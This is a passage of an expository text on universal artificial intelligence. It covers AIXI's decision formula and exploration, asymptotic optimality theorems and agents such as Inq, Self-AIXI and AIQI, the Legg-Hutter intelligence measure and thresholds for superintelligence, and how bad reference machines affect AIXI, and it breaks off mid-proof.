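The formula is easiest to read from the right. $q$ is a program for the reference machine $U$ that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. Each percept may depend only on the actions up to that step. The innermost sum is over all programs that print exactly the percepts $o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m$ in response to the actions $a_1\dots a_m$. The actions and percepts before step $k$ are the ones that occurred, so the sum excludes programs inconsistent with them. Each remaining program contributes $2^{-\ell(q)}$. The sum is Solomonoff's $M$ with actions as an extra input, and it gives a weight to one complete course of events, past and future.

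The square bracket is the reward that the agent would collect in that course of events. The sums to its left average over the percepts, which the agent does not control, and the maxima select the best of the actions it can choose. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see the percept of step $k$ before choosing the action of step $k+1$. The $\arg\max$ returns the best action rather than its value. The agent takes this action, receives a real percept, and repeats the whole calculation with a history one step longer. The formula omits the division by the weight of the history, since the divisor is the same for every action.

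AIXI learns and explores without a separate term in the formula for either. It learns because programs that contradict its observations drop out of the inner sum, and it explores whenever the alternating sums and maxima give an exploratory action the highest expected total reward.

### Two levers

Suppose only two hypotheses remain, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Each pull of the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 under both hypotheses. Each pull of the right lever gives a reward of 0 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. The agent has $m$ steps left.

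Staying with the left lever earns $0.5m$. If the agent tries the right lever once, it learns which hypothesis is true. With probability 0.2 the lever pays 1, and the agent keeps pulling it and earns $m$ in all. With probability 0.8 it pays nothing, and the agent goes back to the left lever for the remaining $m-1$ steps. The expected total is

$$0.2\,m+0.8\times0.5\,(m-1)=0.6m-0.4 .$$

This is more than $0.5m$ when $m$ exceeds 4. With ten steps left, the expected total is 5.6 for exploring and 5 for staying with the left lever. Waiting doesn't help, since each pull of the left lever before the experiment lowers the expected total by 0.1. The gain comes entirely from the maximum that follows the percept, because it lets the agent choose its next lever after seeing the result. An agent that had to commit to the right lever for all $m$ steps would expect only $0.2m$. Under geometric discounting,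 trying the right lever has value $0.2+0.4\gamma$, which exceeds 0.5 when $\gamma$ is above 0.75.

Weights in the ratio 4 to 1 correspond to programs that differ in length by two bits. In general, if the program for the favourable hypothesis is $d$ bits longer, exploring is worthwhile only when $m$ exceeds $2^d$. When $d$ is 20, the agent needs more than a million steps left to justify a single pull.

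### What follows from the definition

The value of a policy in the mixture, at the start, is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi .$$

AIXI maximises the left-hand side by definition, so no other policy has a higher average when AIXI's own prior sets the weights. This result nearly restates the definition, and the weights depend on the choice of reference machine. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) adds that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. This property does little to distinguish AIXI, since Leike later proved that every policy has it in the class of all computable environments.

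A more informative theorem concerns what the agent learns. For any policy $\pi$, and any true environment $\mu$ that has positive weight in the mixture,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability 1 as the agent follows $\pi$ in $\mu$. Leike derives this from dominance. The mixture gives every history at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability, and a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 then implies that the two sets of probabilities for the entire future come together. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two values cannot differ by more than the largest difference between these probabilities. AIXI therefore comes to estimate correctly how much reward its own behaviour will bring.

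The theorem is called on-policy convergence because it covers only the policy the agent follows. In the two-lever example with $\gamma=0.7$, exploring lowers the agent's expected discounted reward, so it pulls the left lever and receives 0.5 as expected. Both hypotheses gave this reward probability 1, so their weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent keeps pulling the left lever forever. Its predictions about that lever are perfect, but if the second hypothesis is true, it gets only half the reward it could at every step.

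### Does AIXI learn to act optimally?

One might hope that this failure comes from the artificially short list of hypotheses, and that AIXI, which considers every computable environment, would eventually find the best behaviour. Lattimore and Hutter gave this hope two precise forms. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the gap

$$V_\mu^*(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})$$

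tends to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far tends to zero, which permits infinitely many serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI has the weak property. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that it does not, and extended the result to any fixed prior over the computable environments. In Leike's version of the proof, the agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of ½ per step, or set out on a journey during which it receives no reward. The journey is so long that an agent leaving at step $t$ can expect a value of at most $\frac1t$. Suppose that a Bayesian agent set out infinitely often. By on-policy convergence, its estimate of its future reward at those moments would have to approach the true value, and so fall towards zero. But this environment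 is deterministic and the evidence never contradicts it, so its weight never falls below the initial weight $w$. Staying therefore always has an expected value of at least $\frac w2$, and an agent that picks the best option cannot expect less than that. This contradiction means that after some step $t_0$ the agent never sets out again.

A second environment is identical up to $t_0$, but exploring afterwards gives access to a reward of 1 at every step. The agent receives the same percepts in both environments, so it behaves the same way and earns ½ per step forever in the second, where it could earn 1. Orseau named this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually judges its current strategy good enough and further exploration not worth the expected loss of reward.

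The result is consistent with AIXI reasoning well. Given its prior, stopping has the highest expected reward, and the agent gave little weight to the environment that punishes stopping. In prediction, the data eventually correct any prior that includes the truth, but the result shows that this does not hold for AIXI.

Bayesian agents do better in narrower classes of environments. Leike describes a result of Hutter's for environments with finitely many states, where the agent can always get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. In these environments, a Bayesian agent whose horizon keeps growing is strongly asymptotically optimal, because thorough exploration takes a fixed number of steps, and their share of the horizon shrinks toward zero. If the horizon stays bounded, the result fails for some priors.

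### An impossibility theorem and a way around it

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, for any computable discount weights, no policy, including AIXI, is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Their proof again uses two actions, "up", which gives a reward of ½, and "down", which gives 0. With $\gamma=0.99$, an unbroken run of 29 downs reduces the agent's value at the start of the run from 0.5 to about 0.37 at most. A policy whose value converges to the optimal value can therefore make only finitely many such runs, so there is a step $T$ after which it makes none. A second environment is identical until $T$, but from then on the 29th consecutive down and every further one give a reward of 1. The policy never discovers this because it never makes a long enough run. Its value therefore stays at or below ½, while always pressing down has a value of about 0.75.

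No computable deterministic policy has the weak form, because an environment can contain a copy of the policy and give a reward of 1 whenever the agent acts differently from the copy. Lattimore and Hutter reply that the world is generally not adversarial in this way, although other learning agents might come close and start an arms race in complexity. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, as with $\gamma_k=\frac1{k(k+1)}$, no policy of the kind they consider, computable or not, has even the weak form. The agent would have to explore for stretches as long as its life so far, and the lost reward would never average out.

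With geometric discounting, the weak form is attainable. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts as though it were in the first listed environment that fits its history, but at step $t$ it starts a burst of about $\log t$ random actions with probability $\frac1t$. With natural logarithms, this gives roughly a hundred exploratory steps in the first million. The bursts have to get longer because isolated random actions would never open a lock that requires a long sequence of moves.

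Later agents use better rules for when to explore. BayesExp starts a burst of exploration when its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the current weights, acts for one effective horizon as if that environment were real, and then draws again. Leike proved that the expected gap between the optimal value and this agent's value tends to zero, and gave an example in which the agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

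The impossibility theorem holds only for deterministic policies, as Leike stresses, and this restriction made further progress possible. The proof requires a step $T$ after which the policy certainly makes no long run of downs, and a randomised policy may have no such step. If an agent explores with probability $\frac1t$ at step $t$, this probability tends to zero, but the sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ is infinite, so the agent never permanently stops exploring.

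Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this freedom to build Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length and follows each with a probability proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a cap that is lower for longer expeditions. Under its prior, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so its probability of exploring tends to zero. In the limit, Inq correctly predicts what would happen under any course of action within its horizon. The gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable tends to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones, provided its horizon stays bounded.

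### The price of exploring

All these definitions compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. An agent that has entered an inescapable "hell" therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter noted this in 2011 and thought it unavoidable for agents that learn in worlds with irreversible mistakes.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or a strongly asymptotically optimal agent at some point loses all recognisable opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself, which the paper calls incapacitated.

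The reason is that the agent cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. For any sequence of actions, some computable environment gives a large reward for completing it, so the agent must try every sequence again and again. If each attempt at something dangerous carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 0.004%. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment yields nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that had found one could safely stop exploring. The conclusion holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

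Suppose instead that, under the first hypothesis, the right lever destroys the agent, so that all later rewards are 0. Pulling it then has an expected total reward of $0.2m$, against $0.5m$ for staying with the left lever, so AIXI never pulls it, however long its horizon. By contrast, an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal must eventually pull it. AIXI's caution depends on its prior, and with the weights reversed it would pull the lever at once.

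Cohen and colleagues conclude that much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, has avoided the difficulty by assuming that every mistake is reversible. Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor who already knows something about the world. Mentee hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control tends to zero. This guarantee is weaker than optimality and requires a mentor who can explore safely.

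### Planning by self-prediction

AIXI's long chain of maxima assumes that at every future step the agent will take the best action, and works out which action that would be. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant, Self-AIXI, that predicts its future actions instead. Alongside the mixture $\xi$ over environments, it keeps a second mixture over policies,

$$\zeta=\sum_\pi \omega(\pi)\,\pi ,$$

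and updates the weights according to how well each candidate policy predicted what the agent actually did. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action now and behaving as $\zeta$ predicts afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest estimate, so only one maximum remains. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

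A policy is optimal if changing a single action cannot improve it in any situation, because it then satisfies the backward equation for the best value. An agent that predicts itself correctly and always picks the best next action approaches such a policy. The weak point of this argument is that the condition must hold in every situation, and the agent may predict itself badly in situations it has never been in.

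The two levers show what can go wrong. Suppose that the self-model predicts left pulls for the rest of the agent's life, even after a success with the right lever. One try is then worth

$$0.2+0.5\,(m-1)=0.5m-0.3,$$

which is less than $0.5m$ for every $m$. The agent never tries the right lever, and its behaviour confirms the prediction. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) accordingly notes that Self-AIXI still needs enough exploration to collect the right data about its world.

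Self-AIXI also needs a grain of truth about itself, meaning that its own policy must be among the candidates in $\zeta$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that the agent's predictions converge to its real behaviour only if this condition holds. But the policy is defined through $\zeta$, so a list of ordinary computable policies will generally not contain it. The known solutions use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some borderline questions at random. With such an oracle, one can construct a class of policies that includes the agent's own.

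The original proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee call unjustified in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). They repaired the proof by making the agent take random actions at a small constant rate, so that it eventually tests every situation it can reach. This version achieves a value within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the best value, where $\varepsilon$ depends on the rate of random actions.

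### An ideal agent without a model of the world

Kim and Lee mainly study AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that has no model of the environment and predicts only how much reward will follow each action. "Q" is the usual symbol for the value of taking a particular action and then continuing with one's policy. AIQI makes its predictions by applying universal induction to its past actions and the total rewards that followed them. It takes the action with the highest predicted total, except that with probability $\tau$ it acts at random.

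AIQI adds up rewards over $H$ steps, so the totals for its latest actions are not yet available. It therefore records a total only once every $N$ steps, with $N$ at least as large as $H$, and rotates through $N$ predictors so that one is ready at each step. It also rounds each total down to one of $M$ levels.

The guarantee is that in every environment of the class, with probability 1, AIQI's gap to the best value eventually stays below any margin larger than $\varepsilon$. For geometric discounting, Kim and Lee prove it under these settings:

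| Setting | Requirement | Example with $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of random actions | $0<\tau\le\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Levels of total reward | $M\ge 10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | at least 1,000 |
| Steps added up | $H$ large enough that $\gamma^H\le\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | at least 66 |
| Period between entries | $N\ge H+\log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | at least 104 |

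The remaining condition, called a grain of truth, is that the agent's hypotheses include, for every environment in the class, the true probabilities of the totals that AIQI would obtain there. These probabilities depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on its predictions, so the condition is circular, as it is for Self-AIXI. A reflective oracle again resolves the circularity, provided that the oracle can also be used to estimate the environment's probabilities. AIXI does not need a hypothesis about itself, only the true environment in its class.

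This guarantee is consistent with the impossibility theorem because AIQI randomises. Lattimore and Hutter's argument excludes deterministic policies, even those allowed a gap below ¼. AIQI's random actions will eventually include any run of downs, so no environment can place a reward after a run that the agent is certain never to make. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is needed because AIQI never stops exploring. An agent that acts at random once in a thousand steps forever keeps losing a little reward, so its gap need not shrink to zero. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires a new agent with different settings. Inq's gap does shrink to zero, because it explores less and less over time.

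The theorem sets no useful limit on how long this takes. With $\gamma=0.9$, the hidden reward in the up-and-down example requires only three downs in a row. Finding it by random actions alone, at the rate in the table, would take AIQI about eight billion steps on average. Constant exploration also exposes AIQI to traps. Any disaster that a fixed number of actions could cause will eventually happen if the opportunity keeps recurring.

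AIXI still has one advantage over AIQI when learning from another agent's experience. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy can become optimal after watching the history that another agent generates, then AIXI does so too. Kim and Lee show that AIQI can fail at this. It learns from the history how much reward each action led to when the other agent chose all the later actions. An action that led to little reward because that agent then acted poorly might have been the best one for AIQI.

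## How does one number measure intelligence, and where does superintelligence begin?

AIXI is the policy with the highest average value over all computable environments, with more weight on those that shorter programs can describe. Legg and Hutter use the same average to measure the intelligence of any policy. They derive the formula from their verbal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they could have chosen differently at each step.

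### From words to a formula

Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent achieves its goals by adding up the reward it can expect, so they have to decide how early rewards compare with late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead after that. With geometric discounting, the discount rate would determine which agent scores higher, and any fixed horizon would be too short for some tasks. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition without an adjustable parameter.

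They therefore dropped discounting and admitted only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The value of a policy is then its expected total reward,

$$V_\mu^\pi=\mathbf E_\mu^\pi[\,r_1+r_2+r_3+\dots\,].$$

Each environment now has its own schedule of rewards, which might end within five cycles or extend over millions. In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), his doctoral thesis under Hutter, Legg adds that this class of environments in effect includes every possible preference between early and late reward.

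A limit on total reward seems natural for a game but strange for the universe, where nothing has to enforce it. Legg and Hutter answer that reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, so the limit belongs to a separate goal system that does the interpreting. For simplicity, they treat this system as part of the environment. It could not be part of the agent, because a perfect agent that controlled its own rewards would give itself the maximum.

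The range of environments should be as wide as possible, but it cannot include everything that mathematics allows. Some environments have no finite description, so nobody could test an agent in them on a computer, and most of these would have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose probabilities a program can compute. These can still be random, as coin tosses are. No known physical law is uncomputable in this sense. Chaotic and quantum systems can be extremely hard to simulate, but a Turing machine with enough time can compute anything a quantum computer can. If physicists did discover an uncomputable process, Legg and Hutter would expect computable approximations to stay accurate in a huge range of situations.

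The last step combines infinitely many values into one number. Legg and Hutter give each environment $\mu$ the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ from the universal prior. The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity. Legg and Hutter reason that an intelligent agent prefers the simplest explanation that fits its observations, so a measure of intelligence should reward this preference on average.

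The same preference can be fatal in a single environment. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for a yes and loses it for a no. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player says yes, but in round 13 the questioner shoots anyone who does. A dim player who has missed the pattern might say no and survive. Judged on this game alone, the dim player would rank higher. The game should count for less in the weighted sum than one in which yes always pays, because the exception makes its program longer.

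The complete formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi ,$$

where the sum runs over all computable environments with a total reward of at most 1. Legg and Hutter call $\Upsilon(\pi)$ the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. Since the weights add up to at most 1, so does the score.

### A toy score

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. Their weights are 0.125, 0.031 and 0.004. The table gives the scores of four agents.

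| Agent | Value at 3 bits | Value at 5 bits | Value at 8 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the most complex environment | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.004 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.080 |
| Specialist in the simplest environment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Perfect agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.160 |

The generalist scores about twenty times as high as the first specialist, as one would hope from a measure of general ability. But the other specialist, which can do only the simplest task, scores higher than the generalist. Each environment an agent can handle adds to its score in proportion to that environment's weight, and in this example the simplest environment has 78% of the total weight.

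A single number lets Legg and Hutter compare any two agents, but it does not show what either agent is good at. For example, an agent that earns 0.25 in the 3-bit environment and nothing elsewhere has the same score as one that earns 1 in the 5-bit environment and nothing elsewhere.

### Ranking simple agents

Because $K$ is uncomputable, nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly. Legg and Hutter instead compare simple agents by working out which regularities each can exploit.

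They rank an agent that acts at random lowest, at least among agents that are not trying to fail. It gets some reward, since some environments reward any action, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also scores very low, because it does extremely well in one environment with a small weight and badly almost everywhere else. If the rules of chess had changed, Deep Blue's engineers would have had to adapt it, while Kasparov would still have been a formidable player.

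In his thesis, Legg extends this comparison to a program that can learn to predict only the sequences 0000… and 1111…. The program is nearly useless, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because those two sequences have much shorter programs than chess does. Legg concedes that Deep Blue intuitively seems more intelligent, and explains that the measure strongly emphasises simple problems. This conflict does not arise among people, since anyone who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. Legg also remarked in 2008 that the field of AI had gone backwards by this measure, because it had moved from simple general systems to powerful narrow ones.

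A basic learner ranks above both the random agent and Deep Blue. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times in ten it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it acts at random. It ranks higher because many environments have structure that it can use.

However, it fails in a game with two actions, up and down, and no observations, where the agent receives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ if its action differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate, but the learner's table has only one entry for "up" and one for "down", so it cannot record that each action is rewarded only after the other. A second learner, whose table covers the last two cycles, can discover this.

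Both learners fail on the playground slide. At the bottom of the slide the agent can rest, for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ in cycle $k$, or climb, for nothing. From the top it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and receives $2^{-k}$ for whichever cycle $k$ that is. Over two cycles starting at $k$, the totals are

$$\text{rest twice: } 2^{-k-4}+2^{-k-5}=3\cdot2^{-k-5},\qquad \text{climb and slide: } 0+2^{-k-1}=16\cdot2^{-k-5}.$$

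From cycle 1 onwards, resting permanently earns $\tfrac1{16}$ in total and climbing repeatedly earns $\tfrac13$, more than five times as much. An agent that looks only at the next reward rests, while one that estimates the next two rewards climbs.

Legg and Hutter conclude that the score rises from the random agent to the basic learner, then to the learner with more memory, and then to the one that looks ahead. This order is plausible, but they do not prove it. They argue that each agent generalises the one before and so can adapt to everything its predecessor could. The argument ignores how quickly each agent adapts. A larger table takes longer to fill, and in the alternation game 99.9% of the available reward comes in the first ten cycles. They say it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents scores higher.

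### A natural zero

The random agent's score is low but positive, and its size depends on how many environments reward lucky actions. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, remove this arbitrary offset by allowing rewards between −1 and 1, so that environments can also punish. With negative rewards, an agent's total may never converge, for example if it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. They therefore include only computable environments in which every agent's expected total exists and lies between −1 and 1.

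Every environment $\mu$ now has a dual $\bar\mu$, which gives a punishment wherever $\mu$ gives a reward, and the reverse. Every agent $\pi$ likewise has a dual $\bar\pi$, which behaves as $\pi$ would if it mistook rewards for punishments. An agent's dual earns in the dual environment exactly the negative of what the agent earns in the original. If each environment also has the same complexity as its dual, the terms of the sum pair off and

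$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi)=-\Upsilon(\pi).$$

An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score must be 0. This includes the random agent and any agent that repeats one fixed action.

For example, suppose an environment with a 4-bit program gives a reward of 0.1 for each of the first ten presses of a lever, and its dual, also with a 4-bit program, gives a reward of −0.1 for each. An agent that always presses gains 1 in the first and loses 1 in the second, so its score from the pair is 0. An agent that presses once and continues only if the reward was positive gains 1 and loses 0.1, so it scores $0.9/16$, or about 0.056. The dual of this agent continues only if the reward was negative and scores about −0.056. In this version, an agent can earn a positive score only by responding to the rewards.

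The result requires a reference machine that treats rewards and punishments alike. Alexander and Hutter show how to build one in which the first bit of every program determines whether the rewards are reversed. On a machine without this symmetry, an environment that gives every agent +1 could have a program so short that even the worst agent gets a positive score.

Alexander and Hutter leave open whether a negative score means low intelligence. Answering every question wrong on a true-false test is as hard as answering every question right, and someone who gets them all wrong may have done so on purpose. They regard the score and its absolute value as equally valid measures. The score measures performance, and its absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push rewards to either extreme.

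### Is AIXI's top score a discovery?

The weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ are also the weights of the universal mixture $\xi$, so the score $\Upsilon(\pi)$ equals $V_\xi^\pi$, which AIXI maximises by definition. No agent can therefore score higher than AIXI, provided that AIXI's discounting is removed and it is restricted to environments with bounded total reward. Legg calls this modified AIXI the most intelligent agent "by construction" and notes that its score is an upper limit for all future machines, whatever their hardware and algorithms.

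The proof would also work for a scale that measured something else. Whatever the weights, the policy that maximises the weighted sum gets the highest score. If the 8-bit environment in the toy example had all the weight, the first specialist would tie with the perfect agent. So AIXI's top score cannot be evidence that the scale measures intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's paper begins with words and then gives equations, but Hutter recalled in The Conversation's *To create a super-intelligent machine, start with an equation* that the equations came first and the English version later. He had also constructed the ordering of agents behind the measure to reflect the equations for AIXI.

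AIXI therefore gets the top score by definition, but theorems about how it behaves can be real discoveries. Legg's case for calling AIXI superintelligent rests partly on results showing that universal agents learn to act optimally in environment classes that include sequence prediction, classification and many kinds of games and control problems. Such optimality was not guaranteed, and Orseau later proved that it fails for the class of all computable environments.

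The top score is also an average over all computable worlds, so it does not make AIXI the best agent in this one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with knowledge of the Earth do better here. Google's self-driving software, for example, would drive better than an AIXI that still had to learn what a road is, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

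### Lookup tables and the Chinese room

$\Upsilon$ depends only on what an agent does. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that passes for human in typed conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. The machine seems to have no intelligence, even though its conversation would be faultless.

The same objection applies to $\Upsilon$. A finite number of environments carry almost all of the total weight, and in each of them the rewards still to come shrink towards zero, because total reward cannot exceed 1. A finite table that lists AIXI's action for every history up to some length can therefore score arbitrarily close to AIXI. But with two possible percepts per cycle, even 100 cycles require more than $10^{30}$ entries, and there is no general method for computing them.

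Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional." They care only that an agent succeeds in a wide range of environments, whether through a clever algorithm or an enormous table, so they leave efficiency out of the definition.

In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating the symbols. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, although the person inside does not. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding improves performance in some environment, then $\Upsilon$ already measures it in part. If it makes no difference anywhere, it is irrelevant to their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They give the same answer about consciousness, emotion and free will, without denying that these exist.

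This answer makes clear what the measure is for, but it doesn't refute Block or Searle, who were asking what the ordinary concepts of intelligence and understanding require. Legg more or less grants this in his thesis. He expects "intelligence" to acquire a technical sense, as "energy" did. Someone who feels full of energy doesn't mean quite what a physicist means by the word, and nobody concludes from this that the physicist's concept is wrong.

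A purely behavioural measure is harder to apply to an agent that has an ability but does not show it. Legg mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking, cut off from his wheelchair and talking computer, and a child who rushes through an IQ test to go out and play. Legg answers that calling an agent intelligent means that some reasonable test arrangement would reveal its intelligence, such as an oral test for a blind person or a bribe for the child. The formula has no term for the arrangement, so whoever applies it must choose how to connect the agent to its environments and how to make it want the reward.

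### Where superintelligence begins

In his thesis, Legg uses "super intelligent" for two very different levels of intelligence. The abstract presents AIXI as a theoretical model of a superintelligent agent, which places superintelligence at the top of the scale. The last chapter is about machines that people might build, and Legg quotes Good's definition of a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human. Any such machine would score below AIXI, but Legg does not specify the minimum score it would need.

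Legg argues that intelligence could far exceed the human level. A brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on 25 watts, while supercomputers in 2008 already used 10 megawatts. By Legg's figures, nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres per second and fire at most a few hundred times a second. Chips carry signals about 4 million times as fast and switch billions of times a second. These comparisons suggest that evolution did not reach a physical limit, but they don't show how to convert speed or size into $\Upsilon$.

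*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, treats intelligence as a continuum and describes three levels. AGI is a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. ASI performs far above that level on virtually all tasks of human interest, which excludes systems such as AlphaGo that are superhuman in only one domain. Universal AI, which the report identifies with AIXI, is the endpoint that ever more powerful systems can approach but never reach.

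At minimum, they require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The ASI should need at most about a tenth of that time. With 20,000 experts, that means beating 200,000 person-years of work within a year. This bar is much higher than Bostrom's 1998 definition, because it compares a superintelligence with an entire research field or a large corporation instead of the best individual brains. A system that matched human experts in every field without exceeding them would fall between AGI and ASI.

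The definition specifies 2010 technology because people can do more with better tools and textbooks. With no limit on their tools, they could match any ASI by building one and giving it the problem, which they could not do in ten years with 2010 technology. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI once adding a large group of humans no longer improved its performance. They rejected this partly because it could make the standard much higher, since people might use AI to extend their own abilities far into the superintelligent range. They also thought it would encourage the mistaken idea that people had become obsolete, when people would still be needed to put such a system to uses they find worthwhile.

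None of these thresholds comes from the formula. Genewein and colleagues write that they do not use the Legg-Hutter score literally, and they see no need for exact cut-off values as long as AGI and ASI differ significantly in score. It is not obvious that they do. If the shortest program for a research problem takes 1,000 bits, the problem has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, about $10^{-301}$, and going from complete failure to perfection on it adds at most that much to $\Upsilon$. The vast number of such problems together carry more weight, but nobody has worked out how much of the total lies on tasks where an ASI would outperform a person. Genewein and colleagues mention limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the optimality guarantees, so they also suggest a softer version that changes only the probabilities.

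Scoring a trained system also requires accounting for what it learned before the test. AIXI begins with no data, so Genewein and colleagues argue that its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture together with its training algorithm. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. Adult humans also have decades of experience before they take the test.

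Nobody knows where humans fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter expect people to spot and exploit patterns in very simple environments. They are unsure about complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. Most computable environments look nothing like a visual scene or a conversation. Legg and Hutter suggest that humans might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, and that only experiments could settle this.

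## Does the ranking depend on which universal computer is chosen?

Changing the reference machine does limited harm to a predictor. If the new machine can simulate the old one using a 100-bit translator, no source becomes more than 100 bits more complex, so the limit on the number of errors on a deterministic sequence rises by at most 100. The predictor corrects any bias the new machine introduced as it sees more data. But if an agent's prior is so biased against an action that the agent never tries it, nothing the agent observes will correct the bias.

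Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the reference machine. If a ten-bit program translates between two machines, switching machines can lower each environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000, so an agent that scores 0.5 on one machine is guaranteed only about 0.0005 on the other. They nevertheless expected, without proving it, that switching between simple machines would have a minor effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. As one safeguard, they suggested limiting the number of internal states and tape symbols in the reference machine.

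In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied the effect of choosing a bad universal machine and called their results "entirely negative". They constructed two priors that fully meet the technical definition of universal but make AIXI perform badly.

### The indifference prior

The first construction is for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. Suppose it has two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter build a machine that treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a key. At step $t$, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one if bit $t$ of the key is 1, and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0. It then passes the resulting action to an ordinary universal machine $U$, which runs the rest of the program.

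The universal prior weights programs as if fair coin flips had produced their bits, so each bit of the key is random. Whatever the agent does, the action that reaches $U$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Experience doesn't help, because each bit of the key affects only one step. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, so all policies are optimal and AIXI's actions depend entirely on how it breaks ties.

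Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, so for a lifetime of a million steps every hypothesis needs a program of more than a million bits. The machine would also weaken the guarantee for a predictor, since a limit of more than $m$ errors allows all of the first $m$ predictions to be wrong. The construction works only for lifetimes of up to $m$ steps, after which the key runs out and the agent's actions matter again.

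### The dogmatic prior

The second construction has neither weakness. Choose any computable policy $\pi$ that never acts at random, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary mixture $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ gives it a reward of 0 at that step and forever afterwards. The dogmatic prior gives nearly all the weight to $\nu$. With the weights that Leike uses in his thesis, the new mixture is

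$$\xi' = (1-\varepsilon)\,\nu+\varepsilon\,\xi .$$

The proof that AIXI will now obey $\pi$ has three steps.

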